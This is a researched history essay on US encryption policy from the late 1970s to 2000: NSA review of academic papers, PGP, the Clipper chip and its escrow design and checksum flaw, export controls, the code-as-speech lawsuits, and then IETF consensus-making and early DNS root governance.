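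The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative, but others at the NSA were considering the same use of the export rules. Researchers also had to worry about patent secrecy orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. According to Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the order didn't include a reason, an end date or any indication of how to appeal. Officials lifted it that June after public protests.

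Research funding was also in dispute. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, had agreed in 1977 to let the NSA review proposals on cryptography, but said it would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding. The NSA had already missed its best opportunity to object when it approved the grant that helped pay for RSA, because Rivest's proposal was so general that the reviewers did not notice the threat.

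In 1980 the NSA told the NSF that publishing the likely results of new proposals from Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and offered to discuss NSA funding for the work. Adleman protested, fearing that his results would be classified. Landau recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the story reached the front page of *The New York Times* that August. The NSA funded Adleman in December, on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days of review. MIT objected to that wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest's grant.

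### Inman's talks and the review of papers

Inman became director of the NSA the same month Meyer sent his letter. As he remembers it, the only buyers of encryption besides governments were drug dealers, and he could not see why young academics cared about it. He went to California to ask. Researchers there told him that commercial computers would soon need protection and that the government would not provide it.

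Inman first sought a law, and his lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could block publication of sensitive work on cryptography for up to five years, with prison for violators. The bill made no progress, partly because President Carter's administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over research and trade. In 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, Inman answered people who thought the government had too much power over private cryptography by saying, "my concern is that the government has too little."

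The talks with universities went better. At Berkeley, Inman made no progress with hostile professors for an hour, until a vice-chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked them what they would do if the admiral were telling the truth. They suggested finding a mediator both sides trusted. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, used NSF money to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Wallerstein says the group had nine members, but Foley says it had more than 20. They included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies. Hellman and Davida took part.

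The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any changes it wanted and whatever reasons it could give. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would be free to ignore the result.

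Hellman voted for the plan, and only Davida voted against it. In his minority report, he said basic research in cryptography was hard to separate from knowledge of working systems, so reviewers would have no clear place to stop. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein, or 25, according to Foley. Wallerstein says it objected to two and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Even 25 was a good share of the papers in the field, since cryptographers published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" discovery might still be published, because journals were considering the papers while it reviewed them. The reviews continued for about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that they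 "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

The compromise favoured the researchers on publication. The NSA gave up censorship, which it had never had the legal power to impose. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms rules to publications was unconstitutional. In return, the agency got an early look at new work from people who had recently been fighting it. Government officials chose all five members of the appeal panel, so it would have been a poor safeguard even if its decisions had been binding. NIH could cut off the grants of biologists who broke its rules, but the NSA had no comparable penalty for cryptographers who ignored its advice. The scheme suited a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, and it was unlikely to survive once thousands of programmers took up cryptography.

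Davida's fear of compulsory review of papers did not come true, but the government kept other controls over cryptography. Companies still needed licences to export encryption, and the NSA still influenced federal standards. The NSA also obtained a promise that the Office of Naval Research would coordinate its grants with the agency. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records that officials used export rules on technical data to restrict what researchers presented at open scientific meetings inside the United States.

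Inman later said the damage had been smaller than he feared, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. Hellman came to distrust his own motives. During the dispute he had told himself to forget about what was right and take the chance to make an impact. He said he would still have done most of what he did, but a documentary about the Manhattan Project scientists made him see how easily he could have talked himself into something worse. His ambition is hard to separate from his distrust of government, since both gave him a reason to publish. Stanford and MIT also had money at stake, because they patented their researchers' methods.

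### Zimmermann releases PGP

Most people could not turn a mathematical paper into a working program. Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, wrote one for ordinary personal computers and called it Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. It used a fast conventional cipher to encrypt each message with a new key, then encrypted that key with the recipient's RSA public key. Only the recipient's private key could decrypt the message key. In the next version, users could sign one another's public keys, so they did not need a central office to verify identities.

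In January 1991 Senator Joseph Biden introduced an anti-terrorism bill, S. 266. One clause called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could "obtain the plain text contents of voice, data, and other communications" when the law authorised it. The clause only stated Congress's opinion, but Zimmermann expected a binding rule to follow and wanted people to have strong encryption first. He rushed to finish the program, missing five mortgage payments by his own account, and gave it away in June. Friends posted it on computer networks. One posting was labelled for the United States only, but copies soon went abroad, and federal investigators later spent three years deciding whether to charge him. Congress dropped the clause after protests from civil-liberties groups and industry.

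Commercial interest explains little of this. Zimmermann gave PGP away. He also used RSA without a licence, and the company that controlled the patent objected. David Chaum, an American cryptographer who was also worried about surveillance, had been designing untraceable digital cash since the early 1980s.

Zimmermann was worried about future governments as well as the officials then in office. He later told Congress that democracies sometimes elect very bad people, and that the wrong communications system would let a government of such people watch everyone who opposed it, which might make it the last government the country ever elected. Senator Church had given much the same warning in 1975.

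## 1992 to 2000: the fight over the Clipper chip and encryption exports

PGP was free but hard to use, and American officials worried more about encryption built into ordinary equipment. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600D, a box that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the federal standard cipher. If both callers had one, the police had no practical way to listen in.

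### The government's case

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) feared losing the use of wiretaps. Courts authorised only 919 nationwide in 1992, and the average wiretap cost more than $57,000 in 1993. But police used them in some of their biggest cases. Froomkin reports that, according to law-enforcement officials, wiretaps had supplied evidence in 90% of the terrorism cases that came to trial. The FBI estimated that they played a part in about 2,200 convictions a year, though nobody knew how many of those cases would have failed without the recordings.

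A classified 1992 FBI report warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the policy that followed, Jarvis and Martin point out that the bureau also wanted to ban any encryption that police could not read in real time. The FBI did not discuss how a government might abuse such access.

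Widespread encryption posed a different problem for the NSA, which sorted foreign messages as they arrived. An encrypted message attracted attention because most people didn't encrypt theirs. If everyone did, the most secret messages would no longer stand out.

The FBI was asking for protection against a future problem, and as late as September 1994 it could not name one investigation that encryption had hampered. Froomkin still sympathised with the officials who had to decide, because nobody would want to be blamed if encryption hid a plan to attack a large city.

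On 16 April 1993, President Clinton's administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip that government engineers had designed for manufacturers to put in telephones. The government would keep a copy of the key to every chip, an arrangement called key escrow, and police would normally need a court order to get one. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) presented this as a balance between privacy and law enforcement. Callers would get a cipher stronger than DES, the police would get no new legal powers, and nobody would have to buy the chip. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that Vice President Al Gore had thought every other option required unsatisfying compromises, while key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue".

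Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, used an 80-bit key, 24 bits longer than a DES key, so there were 2^24, or about 16.8 million, times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for the cost of finding a Skipjack key to fall to the 1993 cost of finding a DES key. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), an account by advocates of strong encryption, reports that a panel of outside experts who saw the secret design gave the same figure and found no significant risk that a shortcut could break the cipher.

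The White House did not promise to keep the scheme voluntary. In its published answers, it left open whether it would seek legal limits on stronger encryption and declined to say that Americans had a right to an unbreakable encryption product.

The government also used its buying power. Blaze (2011) writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials persuaded AT&T to replace DES with Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, at more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES models. The Justice Department ordered 9,000 Clipper telephones and paid for them from a fund of confiscated property, so it did not have to ask Congress for the money. Froomkin objected that officials defended the Clipper standard as optional while using purchases and export rules to make it hard for competitors to survive.

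### How a Clipper call worked

To make a secure call, Alice rang Bob and pressed a red button. Their devices then agreed on an 80-bit session key, which encrypted only that call. AT&T's devices used the method Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976, then displayed four characters calculated from the result. Alice and Bob read these aloud to each other, and if the characters matched, no impostor was relaying the call.

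Before the conversation could start, Alice's chip had to send a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field, or LEAF. It had three parts:

| Part of the LEAF | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The session key, encrypted with a key unique to Alice's chip | 80 bits | Lets the police decrypt the call once they have the chip's key |
| The chip's serial number | 32 bits | Tells the police which chip's key to ask for |
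| A checksum, a short number calculated from the session key and other data | 16 bits | Lets Bob's chip detect a false LEAF |

The chip then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. Bob's chip decrypted the block with the same key, and it decrypted the call only if the checksum was correct.

A police officer who wanted to listen had to:

1. record the call, including the LEAF;
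2. decrypt the LEAF with the family key to find the chip's serial number;
3. send the number to the two key holders, with a statement that the wiretap was legal;
4. combine the two 80-bit numbers they sent back into the chip's key;
5. decrypt the session key with the chip's key;
6. decrypt the conversation with the session key.

The two key holders were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the new name of the bureau that had issued DES, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. The officer combined their two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. With four-bit numbers, 1011 and 0110 would give 1101. Someone who stole only the 1011 would learn nothing about the key, because the missing number could turn it into any of the 16 possible keys.

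Froomkin thought these precautions looked adequate against theft, but he was much less satisfied with the law, under which the government would have had very little accountability for misusing the keys. The key holders had to keep detailed records, but they had no duty to check whether an officer's statement was true. The attorney general's procedures disclaimed any "substantive rights" for people whose calls the police intercepted. A victim could sue whoever carried out an illegal wiretap, but apparently not the agency that had wrongly handed over the key, even if it had been negligent. And because the procedures were only internal directives, a president could secretly change them and have the keys delivered to anyone. In 1994 Representative George Brown introduced a bill that would have let people sue over wilful disclosures, but it did not become law.

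People who feared future governments had good reason to dislike this arrangement. Baker (1994), in *Don't Worry Be Happy*, defended Clipper to the readers of Wired and mocked that fear. He dismissed as "far-fetched" the idea that guerrillas sending PGP messages would one day bring down a tyrant (quoted in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet). He also saw a streak of "romantic high-tech anarchism" in his opponents (quoted on the MIT course page *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*). But Froomkin's objection applied even to an ordinary administration, which could have quietly rewritten the procedures.

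### The flaw in the checksum

Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the NSA invited him to its headquarters and gave him samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer card with the same escrow system as Clipper. The agency agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He decided to test whether someone could use Skipjack without sending a working LEAF.

He found that the checksum was the only obstacle. Bob's chip did not know the unique key of Alice's chip, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key inside the LEAF was genuine. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A cheat could therefore test random 128-bit blocks on his own chip until one passed. This would take about 65,536 tries on average, which took less than an hour. Bob's chip would then accept the false LEAF, but police who opened it would find a meaningless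 serial number and a useless key. The cheat would still have Skipjack's full protection, and Bob would not have to cooperate or even know.

The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the designers had known about the weakness and accepted it. Equipment makers had opposed any checksum because it would let a single transmission error stop a call. They agreed to one only if the whole LEAF fitted into 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum. NIST also quoted Blaze's own remark that 28 minutes was too long to spend setting up a telephone call. Blaze, however, later wrote in a blog post that such flaws had escaped the NSA's internal review. NIST's account of the 128-bit limit makes it plausible that the designers knew, though the agency published it only after the flaw became public.

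In defending Clipper, NIST conceded a bigger problem by saying that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap would find it easier to use a device without escrow, or to encrypt the call a second time. Critics had said the same since Clipper was announced. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to. The scheme could still have caught careless criminals, but only if Clipper became so common that they used it without thinking.

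### The cypherpunks and their allies

The cypherpunks formed in September 1992, seven months before the White House announced Clipper. Their main thinker was Tim May, a physicist who had retired from the chipmaker Intel. On the day of the announcement, May (1993), in *White House Public Encryption Management Fact Sheet*, urged the group to adopt a doomsday clock like the one in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He set it at ten minutes before midnight.

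May hoped for what he called crypto anarchy. He argued that if people could communicate secretly and pay each other with untraceable digital cash, governments would lose much of their ability to tax and watch them. He admitted that criminals would use the same tools to sell stolen secrets and arrange murders, but he accepted this. He wrote that in such a world "the clueless 95% will suffer, but that is only just".

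Many members did not go so far. Among 40 of the most active or influential, 26 revealed their politics on the mailing list. Most of those 26 were libertarians, and few called themselves anarchists. May guessed in 1993 that half the list was strongly libertarian or anarchist and a fifth was liberal or left-wing. Of the 40, 35 were technologists and 23 were cryptographers. Twenty worked in the technology industry and five in law. The average age of the 22 whose ages are known was about 34 at the start of 1993. Only Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, lived outside the United States. At least a thousand people contributed to the list between 1992 and 1998, but about 200 wrote most of its more than 98,000 posts. The quieter subscribers may have been different from these 40.

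Phil Karn, an engineer, told the list in November 1992 that some of its anarchist ideas made him uncomfortable. He wanted to protect his privacy from everyone, especially the government, but had no interest in overthrowing the government by force. He thought "good cryptography will make for good government". Zimmermann came from the anti-nuclear left, and Assange rejected May's contempt for ordinary people. May doubted that democratic governments had any right to rule, while Karn mainly wanted a check on them. May and Karn could work together because both opposed regulating encryption.

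The group's slogan was "Cypherpunks write code". Its members preferred to build tools that would make a policy unworkable rather than lobby against it, though they also planned a boycott of AT&T. Other organisations, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), did the lobbying. At first, the EFF praised the administration's process while questioning the need for a secret standard (EFF, 1993), but it was soon campaigning against Clipper. In the introduction to *Jackboots on the Infobahn*, John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the EFF, called the chip an attempt to establish "imperial control over cyberspace" (Barlow, 1994).

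Opposition spread well beyond libertarians. Kehl and colleagues report that only two of the 320 comments NIST received on the plan were favourable. In May 1993 a trade association of 26 large computer companies criticised the plan's economics. In January 1994 more than three dozen experts, including Diffie, Hellman, Rivest and Zimmermann, asked Clinton to withdraw it, and a petition collected over 50,000 signatures. The government adopted the standard anyway in February. A poll in March found that 80% of Americans opposed it.

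In October 1994, Congress gave the FBI part of what it wanted by passing the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which makes telephone companies build networks that police can tap. But privacy groups won an exception. A company does not have to decrypt a customer's call unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

### Export limits and key recovery

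No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption within the United States, but export controls gave the government leverage over what they used, because companies wanted to sell one product worldwide. The State Department normally refused export licences for keys longer than 40 bits, with exceptions for uses such as banking. Netscape made separate domestic and export versions, but many firms could not afford to and sold the weak version to Americans too. Some software still supported the weak export ciphers long after the rules changed, which left its users open to attack.

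The limits changed in stages:

| Date | Longest key for ordinary commercial exports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 40 bits | Stronger products needed an arms-export licence, which officials usually refused |
| Proposed in the mid-1990s | 64 bits | A private agent certified by the government would hold the keys |
| Announced October 1996 | 56 bits | The company had to commit to building key recovery |
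| Announced September 1998 | 56 bits | No key-recovery plan |
| January 2000 | No limit for retail products | A technical review, and no sales to countries under sanctions |

By 1996 officials had stopped promoting a chip and were calling their policy "key recovery." Private companies would hold the keys, and customers who lost theirs could get them back. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed this as something everyone would want. The police could still get keys from the companies.

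Gore announced the new offer on 1 October 1996. Companies could export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build key recovery into future products. Each licence lasted six months, and a company that could not show progress might lose it. After the two years, any exported encryption over 40 bits would need key recovery.

Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance that month to develop the technology. The alliance grew to more than fifty members, including RSA Data Security, which sold encryption based on the RSA patent. Its president, Jim Bidzos, was one of the loudest opponents of the government's policy but said the technique would at least let companies take advantage of what governments allowed. In September 1997 he wrote in The New York Times that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional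 lives. He later recalled that some members sincerely wanted to help, while others just didn't want to rebuff the government. Jarvis and Martin could not establish whether the companies ever intended to deliver.

The alliance is good evidence of a commercial motive. Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard had all protested against Clipper in 1993, but they cooperated with its successor once the government offered them better export terms. AT&T had also changed sides when the government promised to buy its telephones.

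Meanwhile, the FBI had stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. In July 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told senators that "virtually uncrackable encryption" was among the hardest problems facing the police (Freeh 1997, *Statement of Louis J. Freeh, Director Federal Bureau of Investigation*). In September, law-enforcement officials asked the Senate to require escrow in every encryption product sold in the country, "like an airbag in a car" (McCullagh 1997, *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow*). Critics had warned in 1993 that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and the FBI was now asking for one, but Congress did not agree to it.

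### Is code speech?

The export rules also raised a constitutional question, because people can read a program as text as well as run it. About two months before the Clipper announcement, customs investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann's release of PGP on the internet counted as exporting it. Jarvis and Martin think officials may have encouraged the case to clear the way for key escrow, but they found no proof. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason, so no court ruled on the export question.

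Karn, the cypherpunk who disliked anarchism, set up a simpler test. In 1994 he asked to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code, the form of a program that people write and read, printed in the back. The State Department let him export the book but not a floppy disk containing the same code. He sued, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996, calling the decision a political question. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed, and the Commerce Department then also refused to let him export the disk.

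Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, had noticed that the government restricted exports of ciphers but not of hash functions, which reduce a file to a short "fingerprint" that shows whether anyone has altered it. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher, and officials would not let him publish it without a licence. He sued in 1995 with the EFF's support. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. Later that year she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that they forced people to get permission before speaking. The rules set no deadline for officials to decide and gave applicants no way to ask a court to review a refusal.

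In November 1996 Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 Patel ruled against the new rules too. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one in May 1999. The judges stressed that they were not ruling that all software is expressive. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old ones.

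Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland and another cypherpunk, worried that teaching encryption to a class with foreign students might count as exporting it. He sued in 1996 and lost in 1998, when a district judge decided that source code is mainly functional and only occasionally expresses ideas. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for four states, reversed that ruling, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The export rules had changed again by then, and the court sent the case back to the lower court without striking them down.

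So "code is speech" became a binding rule in four states, and courts elsewhere could choose whether to follow it. The rulings helped people who wanted to publish or teach source code, but they did not establish that a company could export a finished product, such as Netscape's strong browser. The government can regulate even protected speech if it has a good enough reason, and the Sixth Circuit said that national security might be one. In 1994, John Gilmore, a co-founder of the EFF, had described a continuous range from a book about cryptography, through source code on a disk, to a machine that only encrypts. He thought the government benefited from leaving the boundary vague, because people who had the right to export would be afraid to use it.

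### Why key escrow failed

Jarvis and Martin compared four explanations: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, the lawsuits, the deadlock in Congress, and the industry's fear of losing foreign sales. They concluded that the last was decisive. They had asked 55 people for interviews and spoke to 11 of them by video in early 2021, including Baker, McConnell, Bidzos, several privacy campaigners, and William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department.

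McConnell, probably the best-placed witness, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He said officials had heard the privacy arguments too, but found it easier to listen to companies that warned of lost business. Reinsch thought several causes had contributed, but he agreed that the policy could not work if the companies didn't want it to. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had been Clipper's best-known academic supporter, also thought industry had played perhaps the largest role. Microsoft led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations.

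Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed. He said the court rulings had brought the policy "to its knees", and he also credited wider public anger about privacy. He had not seen industry as a big influence, though Jarvis and Martin doubt that he could have seen the lobbying from his post. McConnell recalled that the Justice Department reviewed every paper his committee sent to senior officials and the president, and that none mentioned the lawsuits as relevant to key escrow. This is strong evidence against George's view, unless the department had concerns about the lawsuits that it did not share.

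Eleven interviews are a small basis for a firm conclusion. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and some had careers or causes to defend. Bidzos had led an encryption company's lobbying, and Douglas Miller had worked for a software trade association. Nobody from the FBI's leadership took part. But Baker and Denning had supported key escrow and had no obvious reason to flatter its opponents, so their agreement about industry's importance is more persuasive.

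Baker also doubted the industry's central claim. He said an American company could have sold an escrowed product in Turkey and left the keys there, under the control of Turkish courts. But nobody examined such ideas closely, he said, and nobody would have trusted the NSA's opinion about markets. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee gave the industry's claim some independent support. It found that American companies were losing business for lack of strong encryption. Some were asking foreign partners to add it to their products, which built up the encryption industries of Germany, Israel and other countries.

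Other governments also made the plan hard to carry out. American officials wanted an international system, so that police in one country could get keys from another. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow. France had backed the American position, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil-liberties grounds. On 4 September Robert Litt of the Justice Department told Congress that much of the world was moving towards a consensus for key recovery (Litt 1997, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*). A month later the European Commission rejected key recovery, warning that people who feared monitoring might stay offline. After that, American companies could argue that even friendly countries would refuse products whose keys Washington could get.

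A 1996 National Research Council report, commissioned by Congress, had weakened the government's case at home. In the report, which also documented the use of export rules against open scientific meetings, the council recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States. It wanted officials to relax export controls gradually but not abolish them, and found that wide use of encryption would do more good than harm. It also concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, which made it harder for officials to claim that critics would change their minds if they knew the secrets. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy campaigner, said the report carried weight in Washington because people saw it as independent. But it cannot have been enough by itself to change policy, since the government officially adopted key recovery after it was published.

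In his blog post, Blaze gives a more technical explanation, that the government abandoned Clipper because of its vulnerabilities rather than privacy concerns. In a later, more modest account, he says his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would have failed anyway, because a central store of keys would attract spies and Clipper needed an expensive chip for a job that software could do almost free. None of the 11 interviewees named his discovery as decisive, and the administration pursued key escrow for three more years. His finding may help explain why officials gave up on the chip, but not why they gave up on key recovery, which did not use Clipper's checksum. In May 1997, a group including Blaze, Diffie and Rivest criticised key recovery itself as less secure and more costly than ordinary encryption. Jim Dempsey, a civil-liberties lawyer, said their paper stopped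 officials from simply asking for trust.

The ease of copying encryption mattered mainly because it made credible the companies' warning that they would lose customers to foreign products. By June 1993, a software trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. But copying alone did not threaten the government much, because most people used whatever encryption came with their software, so a few large companies mattered more than thousands of cypherpunks. Baker recalled that the NSA would happily have let amateurs and small firms write encryption if it could have kept every company with sales above $10 million out of the business, because it expected the small ones to make mistakes it could exploit. Denning thought PGP had no effect on the policy.

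The cypherpunks' distrust seems to have been a contributing cause at most. Baker thought the privacy groups would probably have lost without Silicon Valley, but he called the two together a formidable force. He also said technology companies had long supported civil-liberties groups for their own business reasons, so it is hard to measure the influence of either separately.

By the late 1990s, a bill to protect domestic encryption and loosen exports had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House, but it did not become law. The White House acted first, announcing in September 1999 that it would lift nearly all export limits on retail encryption products. The Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad, though sales to foreign governments still faced restrictions. A separate exemption covered publicly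 available source code.

That exemption gave Bernstein, Karn and Junger most of what they had asked for, and the September announcement came only four months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Jarvis and Martin stop at the end of 1997, when they think key escrow failed, so their interviews do not show whether the courts influenced the later decision. The two appeals rulings came too late to explain the failure of key escrow, and McConnell's account suggests that Patel's earlier rulings contributed little to it. But George may have been partly right about the export rules.

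## 1992 to 2026: who runs the internet's standards and names

While the cypherpunks fought their government over encryption, the engineers who ran the internet had less reason to fight it. Federal agencies had paid for the network and mostly left them to run it. The engineers maintained the protocols, the rules that let different computers exchange data, and the lists of names and numbers that computers use to find one another.

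### Deciding without a vote

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's main protocols. It has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists and argue. It publishes its results for free in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. Nobody has to follow them, but a company that ignores them risks selling equipment that doesn't work with anyone else's.

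A working group drafts each standard, and its chair judges when the group agrees. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, advises chairs to ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, because asking whether everyone likes it only invites complaints. Suppose an engineer objects that a proposed protocol is clumsier than an alternative. The others may answer that they already have working code for something similar, and that an untested design might not work between different companies' products. If the chair thinks the group has understood and answered the objection, he or she can declare "rough consensus" even though the objector is still unhappy. The chair must explain the decision to the objector, who can appeal.

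Reasons are supposed to count for more than numbers. A hundred supporters should not outweigh five people who have found a flaw that nobody can answer, and a company should not be able to block a design by sending a hundred employees to oppose it without technical reasons. Chairs sometimes ask people in the room to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a rough sense of opinion without a count. A vote would be hard to hold anyway, because there is no formal membership to determine who could take part. Resnick wrote partly to complain that the system had decayed, with groups letting majorities win without dealing with minority concerns and some participants treating a hum as a vote.

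This makes chairs accountable to the people who take part. Everyone else who depends on the protocols has no comparable way to object.

### Kings, presidents and voting

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the IETF its motto in July 1992. On one of his slides, he rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and declared a belief in "rough consensus and running code". His audience was thinking of opponents closer to home than governments, although out of context the line can look like a declaration of independence from the state.

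One opponent was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival family of protocols that national delegations had been negotiating through formal standards bodies since the late 1970s. The American government officially preferred OSI, and from 1990 it told federal agencies to buy equipment that supported it. The other opponent was the engineers' own leadership, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a small group of senior engineers. The internet was running short of addresses, and at a meeting in Kobe, Japan, in June 1992, the IAB backed an OSI protocol as the basis for a solution. Dave Crocker, a veteran internet engineer, thought the OSI protocol was holding up well on its merits. But the board ended the debate too early, Crocker recalls in *OSI*, and the engineers revolted.

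Clark spoke a few weeks later, at the end of the fourth day of a tense five-day meeting. Russell (2014) points out in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* that Clark worried mainly about the strain of commercial growth and the internet's poor security. Afterwards the IETF took the power to approve standards away from the IAB and began choosing its leaders through a committee of volunteers drawn by lot.

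Russell, a historian, also doubts that the internet's way of working was more democratic than OSI's. The OSI committees had to satisfy many countries and companies with conflicting interests, while the internet's designers had for years needed to please only one customer, the Defense Department. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, Crocker (2026) replies that one funder did not mean one decision-maker, because the designers still had to win over many independent participants. He adds that anyone could read the internet's draft standards, while OSI's were behind a paywall. They may both be right, because federal money spared the engineers from bargaining with rival governments and left them free to argue about engineering.

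### The root

People can use different protocols side by side, but everyone needs the same list of names. Computers find one another by number, and until the 1980s every machine on the network kept a copy of one file that matched names to numbers. According to the National Academies' *The Domain Name System*, the file's maintainers once left out the entry for the machine that stored it. When they issued the next version, most computers could not look up where to download it.

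The Domain Name System (DNS), which the computer scientist Paul Mockapetris specified in 1983, replaced the file with many smaller tables arranged as a tree. To find www.example.org, a computer, usually with help from its internet provider:

1. asks a root server, which replies with the location of the servers for .org;
2. asks a .org server, which replies with the location of the server for example.org;
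3. asks that server for the number of www.example.org.

Providers store the answers for a while, so most lookups skip the early steps. Each organisation updates only its own table. But whoever edits the root decides which endings exist and who runs them, and almost no one can reach an address whose ending is missing from the root.

In 1997 several parties shared the work, mostly under federal agreements:

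| Task | Who did it | Federal connection |
|---|---|---|
| Setting policy for the root and assigning numbers | Jon Postel's office at the University of Southern California, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) | A Defense Department contract |
| Running the "A" server, which held the master copy of the root | Network Solutions, a company in Virginia | An agreement with the National Science Foundation (NSF) |
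| Running the 12 other root servers, which copied the "A" server | Various organisations, including Network Solutions | Agencies had a role in about half of all 13 servers |
| Registering names in .com, .net and .org | Network Solutions | The same NSF agreement |
| Running country endings such as .uk | Governments, or private bodies with their consent | Usually none |

Postel had taken the job as a graduate student in 1972, after proposing that a "czar" hand out the network's numbers. His colleagues trusted him, but nobody had settled whether he or the government had final authority.

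That mattered little until names became valuable. In September 1995 the NSF let Network Solutions charge $50 a year for names that had been free, and no other company could register names in .com. In 1997 a company called PGP Media, unconnected with Zimmermann's program, asked Network Solutions to add about 530 new endings. Network Solutions replied that it needed Postel's approval. Postel's office said it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create new endings without a consensus of the internet community. In June the NSF ordered Network Solutions to add no new endings, and the company obeyed.

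### The engineers' plan of 1997

Postel had proposed adding up to 150 new endings to create competition. When the idea failed to win agreement, his office and the Internet Society, a non-profit association that supports the IETF, set up a committee in 1996 to design an alternative. Its proposal, published in February 1997, called for seven new endings. Competing companies, called registrars, would sell names in all seven and share a single registry that kept the records.

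A policy committee would oversee the system. It would have had seats for the engineers' organisations, the registrars, a trademark association and two United Nations agencies, according to Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky in *An Extended Timeline with Citations and Commentary*. The agencies were the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates telephone networks and radio frequencies, and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The ITU's head welcomed the plan as "self-regulation" and promised only "a facilitating role" in the press release from the engineers' committee, IAHC (1997). More than 200 organisations signed.

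On 1 July 1997 President Clinton instead directed the Commerce Department to privatise the DNS, and the next day the department began its own public consultation. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, reported the objections to the plan in its 1998 policy statement *Management of Internet Names and Addresses*, which became known as the White Paper. Critics had told officials that engineers dominated the process and that businesses had too little say. Others complained that the plan would burden trademark owners and leave Network Solutions' monopoly largely intact.

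American officials also disliked the ITU. Geoff Huston, a network engineer, traces this to international rules for sharing the cost of telephone calls, which sent billions of dollars out of the United States and over which AT&T had lobbied against the ITU (*How Did We Get Here?*, CircleID, 2016). Brian Carpenter, who chaired the IAB at the time, thought parts of the government believed that only the United States could be trusted with the internet (from his book, quoted in Carpenter, *Jon Postel's papers*, 2025).

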